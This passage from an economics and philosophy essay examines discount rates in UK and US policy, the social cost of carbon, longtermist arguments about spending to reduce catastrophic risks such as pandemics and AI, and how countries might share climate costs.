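Most respondents did not simply apply the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, to their own answers. Applying it to their mean answers gives about 3.4%, well above the mean rate they recommended. Many must have considered other factors, such as market returns or uncertainty about growth.

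Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) later put the question to philosophers in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, and found that 91% were comfortable with a rate of 2%. Philosophers can accept this rate even though they have long criticised economists for discounting at all, because their main objection is to a positive δ, which a 2% rate does not require.

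### Why agreement on 2% may not last

Suppose three people all expect growth of 1.5% and all recommend a discount rate of 2%:

| | Rate if growth is 1.5% | Rate if growth is 0.5% | Weight of welfare in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: δ = 0, η = 1.33 | 2% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Ben: δ = 0.5%, η = 1 | 2% | 1% | 61% |
| Carla: δ = 1.25%, η = 0.5 | 2% | 1.5% | 29% |

Today, they would give the same advice about a flood barrier. If economists later cut their growth forecast to 0.5%, Anna would value $1 million of damage in 100 years at about $515,000, and Carla would value it at $226,000. A fourth person, who had chosen 2% because government bonds paid that much, would keep valuing it at $138,000 until bond yields changed.

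They also now disagree about anything that officials don't measure in money. Anna thinks a death in 2126 is as bad as one today, but Carla gives it less than a third of the weight. If one person alive today has a tenth of another's income, Anna values a dollar to the poorer person 21 times as much as a dollar to the richer one, while Carla values it about three times as much.

The surveys are much better evidence that 2% is an acceptable compromise than that it is the right rate. Someone who favours 1% and someone who favours 3% may both accept 2%, even though each thinks it is wrong. Evidence of an acceptable compromise is useful to a finance ministry, which needs a rate that most informed people will accept.

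A survey of experts can offer some evidence about the ethics. Experts have usually heard the main objections to their views and know what those views imply, so a minister who disagrees with nearly all of them should at least find out why. But philosophers could all share a mistake, so counting them is no substitute for checking their arguments. Neither survey could include the people who will be alive in 2126, and the respondents may also be unrepresentative of experts today. An economist who thinks discounting is the wrong way to approach the distant future is less likely to have published on discount rates, or to answer a survey about them.

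### How the UK got from 3.5% to 3%

British departments assess spending under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), a manual that they must follow for proposals involving significant public money. Until 2026 its discount rate for the first 30 years was

0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%.

The 0.5% was pure time preference, η was 1 and expected growth was 2%. The last 1% was an allowance for "catastrophic risk", which covered human extinction, individual deaths and the chance that a project would become obsolete. Nobody had specified how much of the 1% was for each risk.

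The Treasury commissioned Freeman and Groom to review the rate, and they reported in June 2026. Freeman and Groom left δ at 0.5%, raised η to 1.25 and cut expected growth to 1.5%. They also subtracted 0.5% for rare economic disasters:

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

They rounded this up to 2% and added 1% for the risk of a typical project, which gives 3%. The effect of each change is:

| Change | Effect on the rate |
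|---|---|
| Cut growth from 2% to 1.5% | −0.5 points |
| Raise η from 1 to 1.25 | +0.375 points |
| Allow for economic disasters | −0.5 points |
| Round up to 2% | +0.125 points |
| Keep 1%, for a different reason | None |
| **Total** | **−0.5 points** |

British consumption grew by an average of 2% a year from 1949 to 1999 and has grown more slowly since. But the higher η cancels most of the effect of lower growth on the discount rate. Without the allowance for disasters, the rate would barely have changed.

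That allowance reflects the small chance of a deep slump, in which an extra pound would do far more good than usual.

Freeman and Groom justified the rounding with evidence from outside the formula. In June 2026, inflation-linked government bonds paid 1.7% over 10 years and 2.2% over 20. The review's own survey and guidance in other countries also pointed to about 2%. This evidence is not fully independent, because Freeman and Groom had helped run both of the earlier expert surveys.

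The 1% for project risk is the least certain part. Many public projects do most good when the economy is doing well. A new railway, for example, carries more passengers in a boom, when people need the benefit least. Freeman and Groom report that models based on welfare support an addition of about 0.5%, while their central estimate from market returns is 1.9%. These would give headline rates of 2.5% and 3.9%, and the Treasury would have had to raise its rate to match the higher figure. Freeman and Groom settled on 1% partly because their survey respondents suggested values close to it.

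Most respondents to that survey wanted a rate based on social welfare instead of market returns, a position also taken in CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*. They strongly favoured lower rates for more distant effects, and many expected yearly growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. The survey went to a wide range of interested people and organisations rather than a random sample, so the answers are a better guide to professional opinion than to what British taxpayers think they owe their descendants.

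### Lower rates for distant benefits and for disasters

Freeman and Groom also proposed a new schedule for long-term projects. Each rate applies only to the years in its row, so officials would discount a benefit in 2126 at 3% for 30 years, 2.5% for the next 45 and 2.25% for the last 25.

| Years from now | Old rate | Proposed standard rate | Proposed rate for social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
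| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Over 125 | 2%, falling to 1% | No set rate | No set rate |
| **Value today of £1 million in 100 years** | **£51,000** | **£78,000** | **£339,000** |

The standard rates fall because growth could stay slow for a long time, but they fall less steeply than the old ones. The old schedule relied on American interest rates. Freeman and Groom used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs in growth were too short-lived to justify much of a decline. They found a clear decline only when they assumed that the economy might enter a long period of slower growth.

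Freeman and Groom would stop using a schedule of discount rates beyond 125 years, because small errors in the rate then have such large effects. They would instead have officials compare people's welfare directly for projects such as cleaning up nuclear sites, and for any project large enough to change the economy. *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, by the IFoA, the professional body for British actuaries, also questions whether tools designed for small decisions are good enough for projects like these.

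The lowest rates are for what Freeman and Groom call social insurance, such as pandemic preparedness and protection against the largest terrorist attacks. Because these projects are most useful in disasters, officials would subtract 0.5% for risk instead of adding 1%.

This makes a big difference to the case for preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley's benefit of $1.27 trillion, if it came after ten years, would be worth $646 billion at a discount rate of 7%, $945 billion at 3% and about $1.09 trillion at 1.5%. But departments would have to persuade the Treasury that a project qualified, and they would have an incentive to describe ordinary projects as insurance.

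### One η for rich and poor, now and later

The Treasury had been setting η at 1 when comparing people at different dates and at 1.3 when comparing richer and poorer people today, though both values arguably measure the same thing. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both. A pound then counts about 2.4 times as much to someone with half the income, whether the two people live at the same time or at different times.

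A shared value makes little difference if departments ignore differences in income today. Freeman and Groom found that departments use welfare weights inconsistently, and want departments to use them routinely.

Officials would stop using a separate 1.5% discount rate for health. They would convert health benefits into money, allow their value to rise as people got richer, and discount them at the same rate as other benefits. If the value of a year of healthy life rose by 1.5% a year, a 3% rate would reduce it by only about 1.5% for each year of delay, much as before. But the net reduction would depend on how much more people pay for health as their incomes rise, which researchers can study.

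### Showing later generations' gains and losses

Under the old guidance, officials assessing very long-term projects also had to report the result with δ at zero. Freeman and Groom, who oppose reporting several rates, want to drop this test. Officials would instead report a single present value and the undiscounted costs and benefits in each period, so that ministers could discuss fairness between generations separately.

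Undiscounted figures are valuable because they show who gains and who loses. One project might cost £10 billion now and save £30 billion in 2100, while another saves £10 billion now and costs £30 billion in 2100. Ministers should see that difference before anyone combines the figures into a single number. Reporting undiscounted figures also fits Broome's and Parfit's advice to keep separate moral questions out of the discount rate.

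But without the test, a minister who sees only one present value and a chart of undiscounted sums cannot easily tell whether a project failed because it does little good or because the Treasury gives later welfare less weight. Freeman and Groom themselves list both 0 and 0.5% as plausible values for δ. On their standard schedule, choosing zero would raise the value of a benefit in 100 years by about 60%, enough to change some decisions. It would be better to show the undiscounted effects and keep the zero test for projects that last more than a generation.

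### What the Treasury accepted

On 4 September 2026 the Treasury announced that it would cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters. It updated the Green Book on 28 October, the day of the Budget. According to Freeman's university, the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. The 3% rate is government policy, but it is unclear whether the long-term schedule and the 1.5% rate for social insurance are too, because the university's announcement does not list the other recommendations.

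The Treasury presented the cut as a way to assess transport and housing projects more fairly. But a lower rate also gives distant costs more weight. Under a treaty over the Chagos Islands, Britain will pay Mauritius an average of £101 million a year in today's money for 99 years. The present value of those payments is about £2.8 billion at a constant 3.5% and £3.2 billion at 3%. When an opposition MP asked how the new rate affected the cost, a minister replied in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026) that the present value had changed but the payments had not.

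### The United States reverses course

Freeman and Groom note that governments often choose different discount rates even after studying the question carefully. The United States has chosen different rates under different presidents.

Since 2003, American agencies had assessed regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that called for results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate came from the after-inflation return on ten-year government bonds over the previous thirty years. The 7% rate, meant for rules that mainly displaced private investment, was an estimate of what such investment earned before tax. If a rule had important effects on later generations, agencies could add a calculation at a lower rate.

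In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the 3% and 7% rates in OMB's 2003 guidance with a default of 2%. It calculated the new rate in much the same way as the old 3%, but used recent bond returns, which were lower. The change therefore did not depend on a new view about what people owe their descendants. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 guidance and restore the 2003 version.

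Anyone who thinks the discount rate should follow the market has good reason to object to this reversal. The restored 3% reflects bond returns from the 1970s to the early 2000s. In March 2026, OMB (2026) itself forecast after-inflation returns of 1.6% on ten-year government bonds and 2.0% on thirty-year ones. It publishes these forecasts for a different purpose, chiefly to compare the costs of government projects, but they are much closer to the abandoned 2% than to 3%.

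The best argument for also keeping the 7% rate is that regulations can displace private investment, but officials can count that loss as a separate cost, as discussed earlier under market returns.

The British and American governments now both use a 3% discount rate, but only the British rate includes an allowance for risk. It consists of 2% for the passage of time and 1% for project risk. The American rate is an old estimate of the return on safe government bonds.

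### What this does to the price of carbon

The social cost of carbon is very sensitive to the discount rate, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does damage for centuries. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, estimated it at several near-term rates while keeping the rest of their model the same. They did not use 7%, but a simple example can show roughly what would happen. Suppose a tonne does $1.50 of damage next year, and the damage grows by 1.5% a year for 200 years:

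| Discount rate | Rennert and colleagues' estimate | Simple example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $308 | $296 |
| 2% | $185 | $188 |
| 2.5% | $118 | $129 |
| 3% | $80 | $95 |
| 7% | – | $27 |

A regulation that cuts emissions at a cost of $100 a tonne is clearly worthwhile at a 2% discount rate, but at 3% it is worthwhile only if it has other benefits. In the simple example, damage more than fifty years away accounts for about 65% of the value at a 2% rate. At a 7% rate it accounts for only 7%, so harm to anyone born after 2076 barely affects the result.

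Official American figures have moved even more than this. During Trump's first term, the government used values between about $1 and $7 a tonne, discounting at 3% and 7% and counting only damage within the United States. The Biden administration first used an interim value of $51, based on a 3% rate. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency raised its central estimate to $190, at 2%. Rennert and colleagues' results suggest that the lower rate alone would have multiplied the interim value by about 2.3, to $118. The rest of the increase came from newer evidence about the climate, the economy and the damage from warming.

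Britain's new rate has less effect on its carbon values because the Treasury bases them on the cost of meeting the country's climate targets, not on the damage emissions cause. A tonne of emissions saved in 2056 has the same value in that year as before, but its present value rises from 36% to 41% of that amount.

In May 2025, OMB went further than changing the rate and told American agencies to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions only where the law plainly requires it. The Trump administration argues that the estimates are too uncertain to guide policy. They are very uncertain, but that is a reason to report a wide range of estimates. An agency that leaves the damage from emissions out of its calculations in effect values it at zero, while even a 7% discount rate would put it at $27 a tonne in the simple example.

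## How much the present should spend to prevent catastrophe

Officials can use a discount rate to value a railway, but not to judge a policy that may determine whether anyone is alive in 2126. Longtermists think such policies matter more than anything else governments do. Many people who reject longtermism also want governments to spend far more on preventing catastrophes, because a catastrophe would kill people alive now. The two groups disagree only about any additional spending that longtermists would support.

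### The longtermist argument and its numbers

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define the far future as everything more than about a century away. They initially assume that a good life is worth the same whenever someone lives it, and that more good lives make a better outcome. They then argue that the expected number of future lives is vast, and that people today can affect whether those lives happen.

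Suppose humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species. If 10 billion people live in each century, there will be 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) future lives. Settling the solar system could allow 10²⁷ lives, and settling the Milky Way 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ if computers can be conscious. The average over these possibilities depends almost entirely on the largest ones, since even a 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to it.

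Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and 10¹⁸ as a low one. They also use 10¹⁴, for readers who give no weight to space settlement or conscious computers. They then compare three ways of reducing the risk of extinction with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100:

| Lives gained per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
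| Finding large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the most cautious estimate, only spending to prevent an AI catastrophe is more cost-effective than bednets. That result depends on the guesses that there is at least a 0.1% chance of such a catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the second guess.

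Estimates vary enormously even for asteroids, which astronomers can count. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, calculate that a deflection system would save a life for $400, whereas finding asteroids costs more than $3 million per life in the table. Both estimates assume 100 trillion future lives, and the gap comes mainly from different guesses about how likely an asteroid is to end humanity and how much anyone could do about it.

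Greaves and MacAskill also discuss the worry that their reasoning is "fanatical". Suppose a government can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁸ people. The gamble saves more people on average, a million, but it will almost certainly save nobody. They consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, though theories that reject such gambles also have strange implications. They reply that spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, much higher than the one-in-a-million risks that people sensibly reduce by wearing seat belts.

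However, this reply covers only the chance of preventing the catastrophe. The main estimate of 10²⁴ lives could come from a one-in-a-trillion chance of filling the Milky Way, and the spending has its enormous payoff only if it prevents the catastrophe and humanity then fills the Milky Way. Anyone who worries about fanaticism should use the estimate of 100 trillion lives.

### Whether high stakes outweigh other duties

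One objection is that people may be free to choose less than the best outcome. Greaves and MacAskill reply with a "stakes-sensitivity" argument that a person must choose something close to the best option if an enormous amount of good is at stake, the choice breaks no serious moral prohibition, and she sacrifices comparatively little. They think decisions about the far future usually meet these conditions. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a shallow pond. A passer-by doesn't have to ruin her clothes to fetch a child's football from it, but she must wade in if the child is drowning.

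The rescuer gives up only her clothes, but a government that moves money from bednets to AI safety fails to save children who have claims of their own. Greaves and MacAskill point to cases such as fighting in the Second World War, where people have a duty to act although the benefit to any one person is tiny. But they admit that none of these cases involves failing to save many identifiable people. Their argument is therefore a stronger case for taxing rich people more to pay for safety than for taking the money from the world's poor.

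In *Staking our future*, Mogensen argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting the principle behind the argument, and that the non-identity problem is a further obstacle. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the non-identity problem would also undermine the duty to fight climate change, which they think governments clearly have.

### What if the danger never ends?

Many longtermists believe humanity is in great danger. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. But if the risk stayed that high every century, humanity would probably not last long enough for 100 trillion people to live. The philosopher David Thorstad explores this tension in *High risk, low reward*.

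In the simplest model, each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, p. Let W be the expected value of the future at the start of a century. Humanity survives the century with probability 1 − p, which secures that century's value and a future just like the one it had before. If people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, the chance of survival rises by fp:

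W = (1 − p)(v + W)

v + W = v/p

Gain = fp × v/p = fv

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. A higher starting risk makes the cut larger but the expected future shorter, and the two effects cancel out. But a cut of a fixed size is worth less when the risk is high. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.05 centuries if p is 2%, but only 0.005 if p is 20%.

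The model can also test Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI, which implies that $1 billion would remove 0.001 percentage points of risk. If 10 billion people live in each century, and creating a good life counts as much as saving one, the cost per life would be:

| Assumption about the future | Lives at stake | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity lasts a million years on Earth | 100 trillion | $1 |
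| The risk is 1% in every century | 1 trillion | $100 |
| The risk is 20% in every century | 50 billion | $2,000 |
| Only people alive now count | 8.2 billion | $12,000 |

At a constant risk of 20%, the benefits are no longer astronomical, but AI safety still costs half as much per life saved as bednets. If $1 billion removed only a tenth as much risk, bednets would be much better.

Longtermists can change the model's assumptions to favour their case, but a constant high risk still limits the value of reducing it. If the value of each century grew with the square of time, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth this century would be worth 4.5 centuries. The same proportional cut to a 0.2% risk would be worth about 50,000 centuries. Alternatively, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century from now on would be worth only 0.56 centuries.

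The result changes much more if the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.1% in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% raises the chance of reaching safety from 64% to 65.6%. A safe future lasts about 1,000 centuries on average, so the cut is worth about 16 centuries. (Thorstad's text says 160, but the formula and table in the same paper give 16.) The value depends heavily on how long the danger lasts and how far it falls:

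| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

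Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best argument that the danger will pass: richer societies will spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, while most people who expect a catastrophe blame new technology. More research can also create new dangers. For example, a country that learns to push asteroids away from Earth could push one towards it. Thorstad does not examine whether advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period.

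Doubts like these make the hypothesis less likely, but a longtermist needs only a modest chance that it is true. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk per century will fall to 0.01% after two centuries, and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20% for ever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Nearly all of that value comes from the unlikely case, so the worry about fanaticism still applies, though less strongly.

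### Extinction risk as a reason to discount

Stern discounted later benefits by 0.1% a year because humanity might die out before they arrive. At that yearly risk, a benefit 100 years away has a 90% chance of reaching anyone, so it should get 90% of its full weight. A benefit 1,000 years away should get 37%. At a yearly risk of 1%, those weights fall to 37% and 0.004%. According to Schmidt and Barrett, Tyler Cowen thinks the risk is high enough that people should mainly consider the next few thousand years.

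The risk could also be much lower. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's figure of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, a benefit in 10,000 years should get about 18% of its full weight, nearly all of it from the lower figure. Over very long periods, the lowest risk estimate largely determines the average, as the lowest rate does when discount rates are uncertain.

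Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that this kind of discounting can defeat itself. In their model, a person who cares only about herself discounts the future because she might die and because humanity might die out. If the yearly risks are 1% and 0.1%, her discount rate is about 1.1%. Someone who cares equally about her descendants has a rate of only 0.1% if the population is stable, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. If she comes to believe that the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, her discount rate rises tenfold.

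Growiec and Prettner conclude that, paradoxically, a greater threat of extinction gives people less reason to invest in preventing it. They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, because people would then also expect to discount the future less. This exception covers most of the disputed spending. The paradox matters more for slow projects. If a defence takes fifty years to build, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving to use it at a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, but only a 61% chance at 1%. The paradox also does not explain why governments spend so little now, since Growiec and Prettner think governments act as if the risk were close to zero.

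### The case from present interests

Shulman and Thornley make a case for preventing catastrophes that does not depend on how long humanity will last. They think governments cannot base policy on the longtermist argument, because it could justify extreme costs to living people for tiny cuts in risk, and voters would not accept that. They instead use the same method that American agencies apply to road safety. Their figures for the ten-year package introduced earlier are:

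| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people | 0.1 percentage points |
| American lives saved on average, if it kills 5 in every 9 people | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7% | $646 billion |
| Share for Americans who are already alive (80%) | $517 billion |
| Cost | Under $400 billion |

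The package costs about $1,200 per American and reduces each person's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800. Several inputs are cautious. The US Department of Transportation's main value of a statistical life is $11.8 million, and the 7% discount rate is well above the one proposed in Britain for pandemic preparedness. The calculation also leaves out foreigners and smaller disasters.

The assumed cut in risk is the weakest input. With the table's figures, the package's benefits to living Americans cover its cost only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.077 percentage points. At $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, a cut of 0.031 points would be enough. Shulman and Thornley's best estimate is 0.5 points, which would remove more than a quarter of the risk they expect over the decade. Both this estimate and the 0.1-point figure are their own judgments.

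Evidence about the measures against biological threats would help most, because they account for about $300 billion of the estimated $320 billion cost. On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics account for only about 0.3 of the 1.85 percentage points of risk in the next decade. If the rest of the package achieved nothing, the biological measures would have to cut the pandemic risk by a third to lower the total by 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley think Ord's figure is too low for their purpose, because it leaves out disasters from which humanity would recover.

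But the biological measures may be worth their cost even if they never prevent a global catastrophe. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than these measures cost. This argument is the most convincing part of the case because researchers can study how well vaccines, protective equipment and early detection work in ordinary outbreaks.

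The AI figures are much less secure. They come from estimates published between 2020 and 2022, including Ord's 10% risk over a century. A survey published in 2024 of more than 2,500 AI researchers found median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. That survey also predates today's AI systems, and faster progress could raise the risk by leaving less time for safety work.

Better estimates of AI risk would not change the case for this package much, because it includes only about $10 billion for AI. On Ord's figures, that money would be worth spending if it removed about 0.2% of the AI risk over the decade. If the risk were a tenth as large, the money would have to remove about 2% of it. The size of the risk matters more when someone proposes spending trillions.

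### How much to spend on AI risk

The economist Charles Jones has made such a proposal. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. In his model, people spend a share of their income on safety for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or does not. His main assumptions are:

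- The risk is 1% if people spend nothing, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it.
- Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the part that people can remove.
- A life is worth $10 million, η is 2, and future generations count for nothing.

Jones concludes that people should spend 15.8% of output a year for ten years. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises this to 29.5%. He also ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was low or the spending achieved little. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones still recommends at least 1% of American output, or more than $310 billion a year.

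These results look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years adds up to more than one and a half years' output, or about $134,000 per person, and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person.

The model seems to measure spending in ten-year units but value lives in one-year units, so it counts only a tenth of the cost. With matching units, 15.8% is the best amount to spend for a risk of 10%, not 1%. For a risk of 5%, the best amount is 8.3%, and for 1% it is zero. Very large spending could still be right if the risk is as high as AI researchers' median estimates, though their survey was not limited to the next ten years.

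What the money achieves matters just as much:

| Assumption | Cost per American life saved |
|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill: $1 billion removes 0.001 points of AI risk | $300,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley: $400 billion removes 0.1 points of all risks | $2.2 million |
| Jones: the first dollars spent on AI risk | $25 million |

If American lives are worth $10 million each, the first two are good value and the third is not. The figures differ by a factor of more than 80, and nobody has measured any of them. Jones's guess may be too pessimistic for the first few billion dollars, which could pay for research that few people now do. Greaves and MacAskill's guess is probably too optimistic for the hundredth billion.

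Governments could also reduce AI risk by slowing development, which costs less public money but delays the benefits. Jones compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, since each has reason to keep racing whatever the others do. He suggests international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, and a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

In slides from November, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-off risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, a question close to the one in Bostrom's timing model. If η is 1, they should accept a risk of 33%. If η is 2 or 3, they should accept 2% or less, because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption. But if AI also halved death rates, they should accept about 25% even with η at 3. Jones treats dying of cancer as no different from being killed by AI, though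 a longtermist would object that cancer does not end humanity.

### Measures that mainly serve later people

Living people have their own reasons to pay for vaccines, outbreak monitoring, AI safety research and nuclear diplomacy. They have less reason to pay for refuges, which Shulman and Thornley describe as large, well-equipped shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save very few of the people now alive.

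Suppose a refuge for 1,000 people costs $1.65 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving them and allowing humanity to recover. On average, it saves one living person, a benefit worth about $10 million. But if humanity then faces a 20% risk in every century, the refuge also makes possible about 50 million later lives on average, at $33 each. A refuge can be an excellent investment even on Thorstad's pessimistic assumptions, as long as creating good lives counts as a benefit. If its chance of success were one in a million, the cost would be $33,000 per life and bednets would be a better investment.

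Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide how much to pay for such projects. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for later generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. They cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those asked to imagine a much better future. The public may support this spending, but officials could get very different answers depending on how they word the question.

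Longtermists would also divide an ordinary safety budget differently. Ord puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 5% over a century, but the risk that such a war permanently destroys humanity's prospects at only 0.1%. People concerned with their own survival should therefore give nuclear war much more attention than a strong longtermist would. The longtermist would move some of the money for preventing nuclear war to reducing risks from AI and pandemics.

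### What would settle the remaining conflict

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard arguments support only a minimal form of longtermism and leave open whether people should invest far more in the long-term future. Greaves and MacAskill are themselves unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best measures.

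Shulman and Thornley think the remaining conflict is small because extra spending soon stops reducing the risk by much. In their example, safer research and better monitoring would each halve the risk from engineered diseases, which starts at 1%. The first measure adopted removes 0.5 percentage points, and the second removes only 0.25. This shows that safety measures can overlap, but it doesn't show that a longtermist would stop spending, because with 100 trillion lives at stake, even a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would save 10 billion lives in expectation.

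Suppose governments have already funded everything that living people want for themselves, and another $1 trillion would cut the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Counting only people alive today, that would save an average of 33,000 Americans, at $30 million each, or 820,000 people worldwide, at $1.2 million each. Some measures that are too expensive for one country would therefore be worthwhile if several shared the cost. A longtermist, who also counts future generations, would put the total at 5 million lives, at $200,000 each, if she expected a 20% risk of extinction in every century. She would rather spend the money on bednets, which save lives for less. A longtermist who expected humanity to last a million years would count 10 billion lives, at $100 each, and might support heavy taxes to fund the reduction in risk.

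The size of the conflict therefore depends on how much safety the next dollar buys and on whether the danger will pass. Governments could learn more about how much safety they are buying by testing measures before expanding them. For example, they could stage mock outbreaks and record how many days earlier a monitoring system raises the alarm. Whether the danger will pass is harder to study, but researchers could track whether defences are improving faster than the technologies they guard against. But someone who thinks that creating happy people benefits nobody would still count only the 820,000 lives, even if the next million years were certain to be safe.

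## Which countries should pay

Once governments agree how much to spend on reducing a long-term risk, they still have to decide how much each of them will pay. In the 1992 UN climate convention, countries promised to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The phrase combines two reasons why a country should pay, that it caused the problem and that it can afford the solution. Countries have argued ever since about how much weight to give each reason.

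Suppose three countries must share a cost of $100 billion to limit climate change:

| | Rich country | Middle-income country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 200 million | 100 million |
| Income per person | $50,000 | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| Emissions before 1990 (billion tonnes) | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Emissions since 1990 (billion tonnes) | 25 | 28 | 2 |

These figures are invented, but the pattern is familiar. The rich country industrialised early, the middle-income country did so recently, and the poor country has emitted very little.

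### Those who caused the problem

Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), argues that countries should clean up their own mess, as parents teach their children to do. Having to clean up discourages making a mess, and it is unfair to leave the work to someone else. If a country has gained by imposing costs on others without their consent, those others can demand that it bear extra burdens at least as large as its unfair advantage. In the example, the rich country would pay $65 billion, the middle-income country $33 billion and the poor country $2 billion.

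However, many past emitters did not know they were doing harm. Nobody could have expected the owner of a coal-fired mill in 1880 to foresee global warming. Shue replies that ignorance excuses people from punishment but not from responsibility. It would be unfair to charge the mill owner double or triple damages. But someone who breaks something by accident and expects another person to repair it treats that person as a servant.

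Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, thinks that making emitters pay for all the damage they caused is too hard on those who could not have known about it. He imagines someone who unknowingly harms people on the other side of the world by treading on a particular spot. It seems unfair to make her pay, unless she gained something by treading there. Caney would therefore make ignorant emitters pay for the damage, but no more than they gained from their emissions. He rejects the argument that earlier emitters should pay in full because they would have carried on even if they had known, as later ones did. In his view, people should not have to pay for a wrong they would have committed but didn't.

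Emissions made in ignorance of their effects are a shrinking share of the total. Caney cites data showing that half of all carbon emissions from fossil fuels and cement since 1751 had occurred after the mid-1970s. But the starting date still matters a great deal. If the three countries count only emissions since 1990, the rich country's share falls from $65 billion to $45 billion, and the middle-income country's rises from $33 billion to $51 billion.

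Many of the early emitters are also dead and cannot pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on climate justice describes one reply, which is that states outlive their citizens. Britain was still paying interest on First World War bonds in 2015, long after the ministers who issued them had died. Shue adds that living people still benefit from old industry. A baby born in Belgium in 1975 could expect better medical care, food and schooling than one born in Bangladesh, largely because Belgium had industrialised.

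Countries also disagree about whether to compare total emissions or emissions per person. Caney notes that China emitted more carbon dioxide than the United States in 2006, but China emitted only 4.7 tonnes per person, while the United States emitted 19.3. *Climate Change Burden Sharing* (McLaughlin 2019) argues that historical responsibility should mean having overused the world's capacity to absorb emissions. If everyone in the example had been entitled to an equal share of the 100 billion tonnes, each could have emitted 250 tonnes. Only the rich country emitted more than that per person, so it would pay the whole $100 billion.

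### Those who benefited

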